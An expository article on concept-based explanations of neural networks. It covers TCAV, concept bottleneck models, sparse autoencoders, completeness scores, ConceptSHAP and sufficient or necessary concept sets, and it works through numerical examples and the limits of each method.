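# What concept-based explanations of neural networks require from their users, and what those requirements leave unexplained

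## What a concept-based explanation is and what its user must supply

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person could recognise in the input, such as a texture, a part of an object or the topic of a text. The explanation may concern one output or a whole class of outputs, and it is often a list of concepts, each with a number for how much it mattered.

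A common example is an image classifier that labels a photograph "zebra". The older way to explain the label is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel according to how strongly the score for "zebra" would respond to a small change in that pixel. If the animal's flank is highlighted, the viewer learns where the important pixels are, but still has to guess whether the stripes mattered, or the shape of the body, or the dry grass showing between the legs. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes this as the difference between where and what.

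Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed testing the statement "stripes mattered for zebra" directly and reporting one number for the whole class. A heat map covers a single picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about zebras in general has to go through the pictures one at a time. If the ears are bright in the heat map of one cat picture and faint in that of another, the two maps don't establish how much ears matter for "cat" in general.

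The same team tested whether people can read heat maps. They assembled pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each picture, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the captions were wrong. Each network could rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the team ran the networks on pictures without captions. If a network's accuracy held up, it had relied on the picture. Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk then studied heat maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

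That result shows that two heat-map methods performed poorly on one artificial dataset, but it is weaker evidence in favour of concepts. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that people were almost always right when they saw concept scores instead, but according to the original description, the fifty workers rated only heat maps. Kim and colleagues did show that their concept scores tracked the networks' accuracy on the caption-free pictures.

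### Cutting the network in two

A network computes its output in layers. In an image classifier, the first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixel values, each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer produces a score for each class. The list a layer produces for one input is called that layer's activations. Concept methods work mostly on activations because researchers have repeatedly found that a simple linear classifier can identify meaningful properties of the input from them.

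To say this exactly, choose one layer and cut there. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the network as

f = g ∘ h, that is, f(x) = g(h(x)),

where h turns the input x into activations and g turns the activations into an answer. For the zebra photograph, h(x) is a long list of numbers and g(h(x)) is the set of class scores. A concept is then a function c that gives every possible input a value between 0 and 1. For "stripes", c(x) might be 1 for a zebra's flank, 0 for a clear sky and something in between for a faintly ribbed sweater. What a method needs is a second function, e, which works from the activations alone and comes close to the concept: e(h(x)) ≈ c(x).

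The cut separates whether the concept can be read from h(x) from whether g uses it. Activations may hold enough information to tell grass from sand while the zebra score stays the same for both. A method that checks only whether the concept can be read would then list "grass" among the things the network has learned without explaining any output.

The user must choose which layer of the network to examine. Kim and colleagues found that their classifiers could pick out colours at every layer of the networks they examined, but were more accurate on people and objects in the later layers. A user who chooses too early a layer may conclude that the network lacks a concept that it represents later on.

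The methods described so far are post-hoc, meaning that they examine a trained network without changing it. The alternative is to build the concepts into the network. In a concept bottleneck model, the best-known design of this kind, h outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and g computes the answer from those numbers only. If the model outputs 0.1 for "stripes" on a picture of a zebra, a user can change that number to 1 and see whether the answer changes.

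The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) compares post-hoc methods with building concepts into the network. Post-hoc methods are the only option when nobody can or wants to retrain the network, and they don't affect its accuracy. But because the concepts played no part in training, nothing guarantees that the network uses them. Built-in concepts do contribute to the network's answer, but they require a new training run and, in the simpler designs, reduce accuracy somewhat. On a standard dataset of bird photographs, linear classifiers run on an ordinary network's activations identified the annotated concepts with 91 per cent accuracy, against 97 per cent for a network trained to predict them. So an ordinary network learns much about these concepts without concept labels, but a user needs labels to check this.

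### What the user brings

In the research literature, "supervised" usually means that somebody has labelled the concepts. Labels are one of several things a user may have to add to the trained network, and it is more useful to count them all. The table lists what six methods need, based on descriptions by Kůr and colleagues, Poeta and colleagues, and Rocchi and colleagues.

| Method | What it does | What the user supplies beforehand | What the user does afterwards |
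|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Measures how a class score responds to a named concept | The concept, example images of it, contrasting images, a choice of layer | Reads one score per concept and class |
| Network Dissection | Matches single units of a layer to concepts | Images with outlined and named regions | Reads a list of units with concept names |
| Concept bottleneck model | Predicts concepts first, then the class | A list of concepts, a label for each concept on each training image, a training run | Inspects the predicted concepts and may correct them |
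| Label-free bottleneck model | Does the same with machine-written concepts | Class names, a language model to write the concepts, a model that compares text with images | Inspects the predicted concepts |
| ICE | Splits the activations for one class into recurring patterns | Images of the class, the number of patterns | Looks at example images and names each pattern |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rebuilds activations from a large set of learned directions, few of them active at once | A set of inputs, the number of directions, the degree of sparsity | Names the directions, or has a language model do it |

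The amount of data a user must supply varies widely between methods. Thirty pictures per concept, collected from an image search engine, were enough for Kim and colleagues to test whether arms mattered for the class "dumbbell". A concept bottleneck model needs a label for every concept on every training image, so 100 concepts and 10,000 images require a million yes-or-no labels.

The table includes the probe dataset, which is the set of inputs on which the method runs. The choice of dataset can change the explanation. Poeta and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers ran the same method on the same network with two probe datasets. The method gave some units near-synonyms, such as "plant" and "potted plant", but labelled others "chair" with one dataset and "horse" with the other. The experimenters recommend a probe dataset that closely resembles the network's training data. This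 is sound advice, but a user who has only downloaded the finished network may not know what that data looked like.

The last two rows of the table are what the literature calls unsupervised methods. They need no concept labels, but the user still has to make choices about what the explanation will contain. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for examining language models in which the user enters these choices explicitly. The process has four steps: cutting the network and running a dataset through the first part, fitting a model that breaks the activations into concepts, attaching a readable label to each concept, and estimating how much each concept contributes to the output. In one worked example, the user cuts the network at layer 5, uses the first 100 texts of a news collection as the dataset, and picks one of the library's 15 ways of learning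 concepts. The user can also have a separate language model write the labels.

Someone must then interpret the result. Poché and colleagues describe a hypothetical practitioner debugging a network that recognises emotions in text. The highlighted words look plausible, but the predictions are often wrong. The discovered concepts suggest that "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated, so the practitioner checks further and finds that two data sources had numbered the emotion classes differently. It seems realistic to method users that a person would have to find the mistake after the concepts had shown which classes to check.

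The settings can strongly affect which directions a method finds. Suppose each image produced just two activations. One could rebuild every pair of numbers equally well from the two original axes or from the same axes turned by 45 degrees, so the quality of the rebuilding would give no reason to prefer either. Real activations have the same problem on a larger scale. Rocchi and colleagues point out that small changes in sparsity, in the number of directions or in the random starting values can give a sparse autoencoder very different directions with a similar error. Something other than the data must therefore decide between them. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) handles this with an explicit assumption that the concepts follow an unknown distribution from a class known in advance. Yeh and colleagues cite an earlier result that nobody can derive meaningful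 hidden features without any supervision unless they build in suitable assumptions.

Rocchi and colleagues argue that supervised and unsupervised methods "differ not in kind", because both choose a set of directions in the space of activations and describe each input as a weighted sum of them, with no negative weights. A supervised method uses labels to choose the directions, and an unsupervised one uses constraints such as sparsity. The argument holds up well as a claim about geometry, but the difference remains large for a user, since only the supervised method's directions come with names.

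### How surveys sort the methods

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe supervision as a spectrum, using the example of a network that grades disease in knee X-rays. At one end, people label every concept a doctor would check, such as the space in the joint or bony growths on the femur. At the other end, there are no concept labels, and the network forms its own concepts while it learns the grades. Sinha and Zhang argue that more supervision gives users more control over the concepts and more trust in them, but requires more human labour. Less supervision scales easily but leaves users to work out what the concepts mean, an outcome Sinha and Zhang call "low-trust".

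The spectrum covers only networks with built-in concepts, and the trade-off is inferred from how the methods work, without any measurement of trust. The same survey gives reasons to doubt the supervised end. It cites a study in which researchers masked the part of an image that contained a concept, and the bottleneck models still output values for it. It also lists leakage, where a concept's predicted value carries information beyond the concept it is named after. So although a labelled concept has a reliable name, its predicted values may not represent what the name says. Dropping the labels saves work before training, but part of that work comes back afterwards, when someone has to look at example images and decide what each concept is.

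Poeta and colleagues sort the methods into nine categories by whether the user can change the network, whether the user has labelled concepts, and a third question that depends on the first two answers. Three categories are post-hoc: methods that relate labelled concepts to output classes, methods that assign labelled concepts to single units, and methods that find concepts without labels. The other six are networks with concepts built in. Two of these use concept labels, either from the task's own training data or from a separate dataset. Two use no concept labels and learn either groups of similar inputs or prototypes, which are pieces of training examples that the network stores and compares with each new input. One combines a few labelled concepts with unlabelled ones, and one uses concepts written by a language model.

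A newcomer could use the scheme to pick a method in a few minutes. The scheme covers papers up to July 2023, and its tables of methods contain no sparse autoencoders, which would fall among the post-hoc methods without labels. It again divides methods mainly by labels, so two methods in the same category can differ considerably in the settings, extra models and hours of reading they require.

### Two gaps

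Whatever the user supplies also limits what the explanation can contain. The first gap is concepts nobody asked about. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image classifier that had no gender labels among its classes. They found this because they had collected pictures for gender. A team that tested only colours and textures would have produced a correct report that missed the bias. Matching units to labelled regions has the same weakness. Poeta and colleagues note that this method misses a concept people would recognise if the dataset has no label for it. Unsupervised discovery helps because nobody has to think of the concept first, but it can only find patterns that occur in the inputs the user chose to run.

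The second gap is behaviour that the chosen concepts do not account for. A high score for "stripes" shows that stripes are related to the output, but Yeh and colleagues warn that several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the one that matters most remains undiscovered. In the caption experiment, a test for "wheels" might have come out positive for cabs even if the network relied mostly on the word "cab" at the bottom of the picture. Methods that discover concepts without labels can also leave this gap, because they can return a set of concepts too small to reproduce the network's answers. The completeness of a set of concepts is the share of the network's output that one can recover from those concepts alone.

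The two gaps overlap, but closing one does not always close the other. A network may have learned to distinguish dozens of grasses that play no part in the label "zebra". A user who never asks about grass misses some of what the network has learned but can still explain that label fully. A user might also test every concept that has a name and still fail to explain the label fully, if part of it depends on a pattern that has no name.

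## How to measure how much of a network an explanation covers

A direct way to measure completeness is to throw away everything in a layer except the concept values and count how often the network still reaches the right answer. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned that count into a score. Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes and is right 90 per cent of the time, while guessing gives 10 per cent. If the concept values alone give 74 per cent, the completeness score is

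(74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 64 / 80 = 0.8.

The concepts recover four fifths of the accuracy that the network has beyond guessing.

To get the 74 per cent, the user needs a set of concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that each stand for one concept. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Split the input into parts, such as overlapping patches of a photograph. For each patch and each concept vector, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. A large sum means that the patch is close to the concept.
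2. Set every sum below a threshold to zero, because a low value shows only that the patch is not close to the concept. Then rescale each patch's values to a common length.
3. Train a small extra network, the readout, to turn the concept values back into a full set of activations.
4. Feed those activations into the unchanged second part of the network, g, and count how often the top class matches the correct label.

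Write v(x) for the concept values of input x, r for the readout, y for the correct label and a for the accuracy of guessing. The score is then

completeness = (max over r of P[g(r(v(x))) gives y] − a) / (P[f(x) gives y] − a).

Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer readout with 500 hidden units. Keeping g ties the score to the network under study and leaves less to train than a new classifier on the concept values would.

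The accuracies in the score are both measured against the correct labels, so the score doesn't measure how often the concepts reproduce the network's answers. Out of 100 photographs, the network above is right on 90 and the readout on 74. Depending on which photographs each gets right, the two could give the same answer on as few as 64 or as many as 84. Someone who wants to explain the network's mistakes also needs to know how often the two agree.

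For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no answer, nobody has to train a readout. Suppose half the photographs contain stripes, and the network answers "zebra" for 90 per cent of those and for 30 per cent of the rest. Someone who knows only whether there are stripes does best by guessing "zebra" when there are and "not zebra" when there aren't. That guess matches the network 90 per cent of the time in one half and 70 per cent in the other, so 80 per cent overall. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives the general formula for the accuracy term in the score. With answers coded as +1 and −1, it is

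½ + ½ × (|average answer with the concept| × share of inputs with it + |average answer without it| × share without it).

Here the averages are 0.8 and −0.4, and the formula again gives 0.8.

A set of concepts can score very differently from the same concepts taken separately. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme case in which ten properties are each present with a probability of one half, and a network answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Knowing nine of the ten leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, so nine correct concepts score 0 and ten score 1. In their later review, Yeh and colleagues advise users to label more concepts when the score is too low. A user who followed that advice here would add nine relevant concepts one at a time and see no improvement. Real networks are unlikely to be this extreme, but a low score doesn't show that the concepts in the set are irrelevant.

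### Dividing the score among the concepts

When a set of concepts has a high score, a user will usually want to know which concepts are responsible. The drop in score from removing one concept is not enough to show this, because it depends on which other concepts remain. Yeh and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a group's total gain among its members, and call the result ConceptSHAP. It averages a concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could be added to the set.

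Say "stripes" alone scores 0.6, "mane" alone scores 0.4, and the two together score 0.8. If stripes come first they add 0.6, and if they come after the mane they add 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so their share is 0.5. The mane adds 0.4 or 0.2, so its share is 0.3. In general, for m concepts and completeness score η, the share of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)].

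This is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the score of the whole set. Two concepts that always contribute equally get equal shares. A concept that never changes the score gets nothing. The shares for a weighted sum of two completeness scores are the same weighted sum of the shares for each score. In the odd-number example, each of the ten properties gets 0.1, although none scores anything alone. TCAV might miss them, because it measures only the effect of small steps towards one concept at a time.

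Calculating each concept's share takes a lot of computation. Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts for a dataset of animal photographs. These form about nine quadrillion subsets, too many to evaluate one by one, so the team estimated the shares by regression. Finding the concepts and estimating their shares took about three hours on one graphics card.

Yeh and colleagues also used completeness to search for concepts. Their method trains the concept vectors and the readout together to raise accuracy, with an added term that favours vectors close to actual patches and far from one another. To test it, they built a dataset in which they knew the right concepts. Each picture could contain up to 15 shapes in random colours, and only five of the shapes affected the 15 yes-or-no labels. For instance, one label depended on whether shape 3 was present, and another on whether exactly one of shapes 2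 and 3 was. They trained a network on 48,000 pictures, and it reached an accuracy of 0.999 on 12,000 others.

Several methods then each had to find five concepts. Eight of twenty graduate students evaluated each method. They looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and picked the shape the patches had in common. Every student who saw the completeness-based method's concepts identified all five relevant shapes. With the other methods, students identified an average of 2.75 to 3.9 relevant shapes. Those methods missed shapes partly because they returned the same shape twice or a shape that had no effect on the labels.

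The result is clear, but the dataset made the task easier because five concepts were enough and every method was given the correct number to find. The test also measured only which shapes the methods found, not whether ConceptSHAP divides credit correctly among concepts.

For a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, four discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Their published shares (0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141) add up to 0.90, though the first condition requires 0.97. The regression may account for the difference. Yeh and colleagues also checked the concepts without any readout, by adding typical phrases for one concept to the end of every review. The average score for "positive" started at 0.516. Phrases from a concept full of words like "worst" and "awful" lowered it to 0.103, and phrases from one full of words like "excellent" raised it to 0.678. Random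 sentences left it at 0.498. The concept with the largest share, built around milder words such as "not" and "too", lowered the score only to 0.364. A large share therefore doesn't mean a strong effect on any one review. The team guesses that the milder concept helps with weakly negative sentences that "worst" and "awful" don't catch.

### Bounding the error

Accuracy is a coarse measure, since an output can change considerably before the top class changes. Kůr and colleagues use the outputs themselves and need no correct labels. They treat the concepts as a compressed copy of the activations. An encoder turns the activations into concept values, and a decoder turns them back into activations. They then define three errors, each a root mean square, which is calculated by squaring the difference for every input, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

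- Reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt activations.
- Fidelity error is the difference between the network's output and the output of g on the rebuilt activations.
- Completeness error is the smallest difference from the network's output that any function of the concept values could achieve.

These errors always satisfy

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

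where L limits how fast g can change: if two sets of activations lie a distance d apart, their outputs differ by at most L × d.

A layer with two numbers, z₁ and z₂, shows why. Each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is g = 3z₁ + z₂. The reconstruction from the concept set preserves z₁ but replaces z₂ with 0.

| z₁ | z₂ | Network's output | Output after rebuilding | Best guess from z₁ alone |
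|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Half of the time, the rebuilt activations are wrong by 1, so the reconstruction error is √½, or about 0.71. The output after rebuilding is also wrong by 1 half the time, so the fidelity error is 0.71 too. Since z₂ adds 0 or 1 with equal chance, the best guess from z₁ alone is 3z₁ + 0.5. That guess is always off by 0.5, so the completeness error is 0.5.

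Completeness error can never exceed fidelity error, because completeness error uses the best function of the concept values, and decoding and then applying g is one such function. The other inequality uses L, the most the output can change per unit of distance. The output changes fastest along the direction (3, 1), so L = √(3² + 1²) = 3.16. The bound is 3.16 × 0.71 = 2.24, about three times the actual fidelity error. It is loose because L is the rate of change in the worst direction, while the only mistake is in z₂, which has a weaker effect on the output.

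Real networks behave similarly. Kůr and colleagues tested the bound on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with five ways of finding concepts and sets of 5, 25 and 50 concepts. When they cut the network just before its last layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound. When they cut it one stage earlier, the error was about a tenth of the bound, because that stage has separate activations for 49 locations in the image, and errors at different locations partly cancel when the network averages them. The team also trained replacements for the decoder and g, and the best of these lowered the error by no more than about 9 per cent. They therefore found no use of the concepts that was much better than rebuilding the activations, although no experiment can try every function.

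The bound guarantees that the concepts are nearly complete when both the reconstruction error and L are small, but a large reconstruction error does not show that they are incomplete. Suppose the example has a third number z₃, again 0 or 1 with equal chance, which g ignores. A concept set with z₁ and z₂ still explains every output perfectly, but it misses z₃ and has a reconstruction error of 0.71. For someone who wants to know everything a layer has learned, the relevant measure is therefore reconstruction error, not completeness. Concepts can also be incomplete despite a small reconstruction error if g is steep, which means that L is large. Yeh and colleagues warn that two sets of activations can be very close and still lead to different answers after many further layers.

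### Contributions that add up to the prediction

Many explanations list a contribution for each concept, such as "stripes +3, grass +1". Attribution completeness means that these contributions, plus a fixed baseline, add up to the network's output for the input being explained. ConceptSHAP's shares also add up, but to a score for a whole dataset.

Kůr and colleagues examine three common ways of computing a concept's contribution. Insertion starts with all concepts at zero, sets one to its actual value and records the change in the output. Occlusion starts with all concepts at their actual values, sets one to zero and records how much the output drops. Gradient-times-input multiplies the concept's actual value by the slope of the output with respect to that concept, measured with all concepts at their actual values. If the output is a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant, all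 three methods give the same contributions, which add up exactly to the output minus the constant.

The contributions add up to the output computed from the rebuilt activations. In the two-number example, an input with z₁ = z₂ = 1 has an output of 4. The only concept contributes 3 and the baseline is 0, so the concept set lost the remaining 1. Contributions can therefore add up exactly to the rebuilt output and still fall short of the network's output. In general, the gap between the contributions and the network's output is at most the fidelity error plus the amount by which the contributions fail to add up to the rebuilt output.

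That second error appears when concepts interact. Suppose the output g is the product of two concepts, so it is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, and consider an input where both are present. Insertion gives each concept 0, because adding either one alone leaves the output at 0. Occlusion gives each concept 1, because removing either one reduces the output to 0, and gradient-times-input also gives each concept 1. The totals are 0, 2 and 2, but the correct total is 1, so none of the three lists of scores is complete, even though the concept set is complete because the two values determine the output exactly. A Shapley value would give each concept one half, because it averages over both orders of adding the concepts.

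Kůr and colleagues bound this second error based on how sharply the output curves. But in their experiment with a nonlinear decoder, that bound plus the fidelity error was hundreds of times the actual gap between the contributions and the network's output. The exact result applies when the decoder is linear and the user explains a class score at the network's last layer, but it no longer holds if the scores are converted into probabilities.

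### Sufficient and necessary sets of concepts

All the measures so far average over a dataset. For a single prediction, a user may prefer to know which concepts were enough to produce it and which would have to be removed to change it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines both ideas exactly. The definitions rely on erasure, which means editing the activations until a concept's value is zero while changing the rest as little as possible.

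A minimal sufficient set of concepts, or abductive explanation, preserves the prediction when the user keeps the whole set and erases any or all of the other concepts. A minimal necessary set, or contrastive explanation, changes the prediction when the user erases the whole set and keeps all the other concepts. In both cases, no smaller part of the set has the same effect.

Suppose a network calls a picture a zebra as long as its activations contain either stripes or both a mane and dry grass. The minimal sufficient sets are {stripes} and {mane, grass}, and the minimal necessary sets are {stripes, mane} and {stripes, grass}. Erasing only the stripes doesn't change the prediction, because the mane and grass together are still sufficient. A user who erased one concept at a time would conclude that none of the three matters.

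Applying the definition literally is impractical for a large vocabulary. Confirming that two concepts out of 300 are sufficient would require trying every combination of the other 298. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction from the original one to another. A single run with all the other concepts erased is then enough to check sufficiency. They report evidence that the assumption fits the networks they tested. The assumption fails for the odd-number network, where restoring one property reverses the answer.

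In these experiments, the user supplied a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words, an erasure procedure, and CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. CLIP turned captions into concept vectors, so nobody had to label images, but the team also had to learn a mapping between CLIP's activations and those of the network under study.

One prediction can have many explanations. For correctly classified cars, one of the searches found on average about 550 minimal sufficient sets and 1,600 minimal necessary sets per image. For satellite pictures of lakes that a network mistook for pasture, the same search found over 10,000 sufficient sets per image. Most of these explanations apply to only a few images, but in each of the four cases in the main results, five or fewer were enough to cover every image under at least one erasure procedure.

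That coverage sounds better than it is because the team included only images for which keeping the entire vocabulary preserved the prediction. This test could exclude an image whose classification depended on something outside the vocabulary. With one erasure procedure and an older network, VGG19, there were often no images left, so the team dropped that combination. The figure of five explanations therefore describes only the images that passed the test, and a user would also want to know what share passed.

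### What a high score shows

A high completeness score shows that a trained readout, followed by the rest of the network, can turn the concept values into the right answers. Suppose most zebras in a dataset stand on dry grass and no other animal does. A readout that receives only a value for "dry grass" can learn to produce the activations of a striped animal, and g, the unchanged second part of the network, will then output "zebra". The score for "dry grass" would be high even if the original network relied on stripes. Keeping g fixed doesn't prevent this, because the readout produces g's input. The experiment with phrases added to film reviews is better evidence of what the network uses, since it changes the network's input and involves no readout.

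Training can also make the score too low. The score is defined using the best possible readout, but in practice the user has only the best one found in training, which may miss information that is there.

The score also holds only for the data on which the user computed it. If the user added photographs of horses on dry grass, the score for "dry grass" would fall without any change to the network. Kůr and colleagues' errors have the same limit, because they are averages over the inputs the user chose. When the data are unbalanced, the score also depends heavily on what the user takes as chance accuracy. If 90 per cent of the inputs belong to one of two classes, a readout that ignores the concepts and always predicts that class is right 90 per cent of the time. For a network with 95 per cent accuracy, that readout scores (90 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 0.89 if the user sets chance at 50 per cent,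 as for a coin toss, and 0 if the user sets it at 90 per cent, the share of the larger class.

A set of concepts can be complete without meaning anything to a person. In the two-number example, the sum z₁ + z₂ and the difference z₁ − z₂ are enough to rebuild both numbers exactly, so all three errors are zero. But if z₁ stood for stripes and z₂ for a mane, neither the sum nor the difference would be a property that anyone looks for in a picture. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a high score with concepts that make no sense to people may mean that the network relies on things people find hard to understand. The network could also be relying on ordinary properties that the method has mixed together.

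Their own results illustrate the problem. They prove that principal component analysis, a standard technique that picks the directions along which the activations vary most, maximises a variant of the score under very strict conditions. They also showed ten people four patches for a concept and asked which of three further patches belonged with them. People were right 27 per cent of the time for the principal components, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. They were right 73 per cent of the time for the team's own concepts and 60 per cent for concepts from simple clustering. With thirty answers per method, the gap between those last two is only four answers, but the principal components clearly did badly.

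*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) makes a similar objection to a related score, which measures information rather than accuracy. The paper concerns networks that pass extra, unnamed numbers to the final step alongside their concepts. If the network computes those numbers from the concepts, the score can reach its maximum even though nobody can tell what the numbers represent. Canizales and colleagues' sets can also be odd. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the five most widely shared explanations for satellite pictures of annual crops, and one explanation for ships combined "sausage" with "boat", "wreck" and "sea".

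Concept bottleneck models have zero completeness error by Kůr and colleagues' definition, whatever the input, because their final step receives only the concept values. The error remains zero even if leakage causes the value named "stripes" to carry information about something else.

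## Concepts defined by labelled examples

A user who wants to know whether stripes matter to a network can define "stripes" by example, with one set of pictures that have stripes and another set that don't. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, is the best-known method that works this way. Kim and colleagues designed it for people with little knowledge of machine learning. It has seven steps:

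1. Collect positive examples of the concept, sometimes as few as thirty pictures.
2. Collect negative examples, usually random photographs.
3. Choose a layer, run both sets through the network up to that layer and record the activations.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It draws a flat boundary between them, and the direction at right angles to that boundary, on the side of the positive examples, is the concept vector.
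5. For each image of the class under study, compute the gradient of the class score, which lists how fast the score would rise with each activation. Multiply the gradient and the concept vector entry by entry and add up the results. This sum, the directional derivative, is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move towards the concept.
6. Count the images for which the sum is positive and divide by the number of images. The result is the TCAV score.
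7. Repeat the training with fresh random negatives, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

With v for the concept vector and gₖ for the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class k, steps 5 and 6 are

S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of images in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in class k).

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the vector for "stripes" is (0.8, 0.6), and the user has five pictures of zebras.

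| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra score | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. The score doesn't depend on how large each derivative is. If the gradient of picture 4 were ten times as long, its derivative would be −5 and the average over the five pictures would fall from 0.52 to −0.38, but the TCAV score would stay at 0.8. A score of 0.8 means that a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for 80 per cent of the pictures, not that stripes account for 80 per cent of the zebra score.

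The t-test is needed because a linear classifier produces a vector for any two sets of pictures, including two random ones. In the original experiments, it removed a result in which "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer. But the test is easier to pass than it sounds. With 500 runs, an average score of 0.52 is enough if the scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run. Only the negatives change between runs, so if the thirty pictures of stripes have blue backgrounds, all 500 vectors will lean towards blue and the scores will agree because of the backgrounds. In their review, Yeh and colleagues describe a comparison with the scores of concepts whose positive examples are also random pictures, which is harder to pass by accident.

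Kim and colleagues corrected their significance test for two hypotheses. A user who tests forty irrelevant concepts at the usual 5 per cent level should expect two to pass by chance, unless the correction covers all forty.

### Two checks on the scores

Kim and colleagues checked the scores on the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. For each class, they built one concept vector from the pictures and another from the captions, shuffling all the other pixels so that only the caption was recognisable. For cabs, accuracy on pictures without captions suggested that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture concept had the higher score. For cucumbers, the networks trained on more wrong captions were more accurate without captions and had higher scores for the picture concept.

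This was an easy case, though, because a word printed along the bottom of a picture looks nothing like a cucumber. Most users want to separate concepts that are much more alike.

The second check involved diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form), and the team tested whether it relied on the signs that doctors look for. At grade 4, relevant signs such as laser treatment scars scored high, and an irrelevant one scored low. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm that is more common at grade 2 also scored fairly high. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and this score suggested why. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight at grade 1.

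She can't do that with TCAV, which only measures how concepts influence the network's predictions. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't check whether the network would stop making the mistake if it ignored the aneurysms. A network can also grade correctly using signs that doctors don't use, so a mismatch with medical practice isn't in itself an error.

### What each input decides

The positive examples determine what the concept means, which can differ from the label the user gives them. Kim and colleagues built a vector from photographs labelled "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it. The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the vector had encoded suits and ties. A user can check for this with little effort by sorting a few hundred pictures before computing any score.

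A concept vector can also encode position. Many image networks keep separate activations for each location in the picture, and TCAV joins them into one long list, so the vector has a separate weight for each location. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) showed that a vector trained on pictures with stripes on the left can come to represent "stripes on the left". The paper also used this effect to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears, which a user can do by comparing a left-hand vector with a right-hand one.

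The negative examples determine what the concept is contrasted with. Suppose, for simplicity, that the concept vector is the average activations of the positives minus the average activations of the negatives, as in some later methods. Let the averages be (3, 2) for striped pictures, (1, 1) for random photographs and (3, 0) for dotted pictures. Striped minus random is (2, 1), and striped minus dotted is (0, 2). If the gradient of the class score for an image is (−1, 1), the derivative is −1 with the first vector and 2 with the second. The same striped pictures therefore give a concept that lowers the class score when the negatives are random photographs and raises it when they are dotted pictures.

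Kim and colleagues deliberately train some classifiers to tell one concept from another, such as brown hair from black hair, or stripes from dots and meshes together. Each classifier gives a relative concept vector. Many of their published scores are relative, including the one for stripes and zebras. Yeh and colleagues point out that relative scores are most useful for deciding which of several concepts matters most. They are less useful for deciding whether a concept matters at all, because stripes can score higher than dots and meshes even if the network makes little use of any texture.

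How much the choice of negatives matters depends on how different the alternative sets are. In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) trained vectors for "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle" ten times each, drawing new random negatives from the same pool each time. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, depending on the concept and the network. Nicolson and colleagues re-examined a published use of concept vectors in skin cancer diagnosis and found that the choice of negative set could substantially change a vector's meaning.

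The choice of layer decides which stage of the computation the score describes. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while the link between a concept for race and the class "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the last layer. One might hope that the vectors for a concept at two layers are versions of the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues give that hope an exact form. If F turns the activations a of the earlier layer into those of the later one, the vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent when

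F(a + v₁) = F(a) + v₂ for every input.

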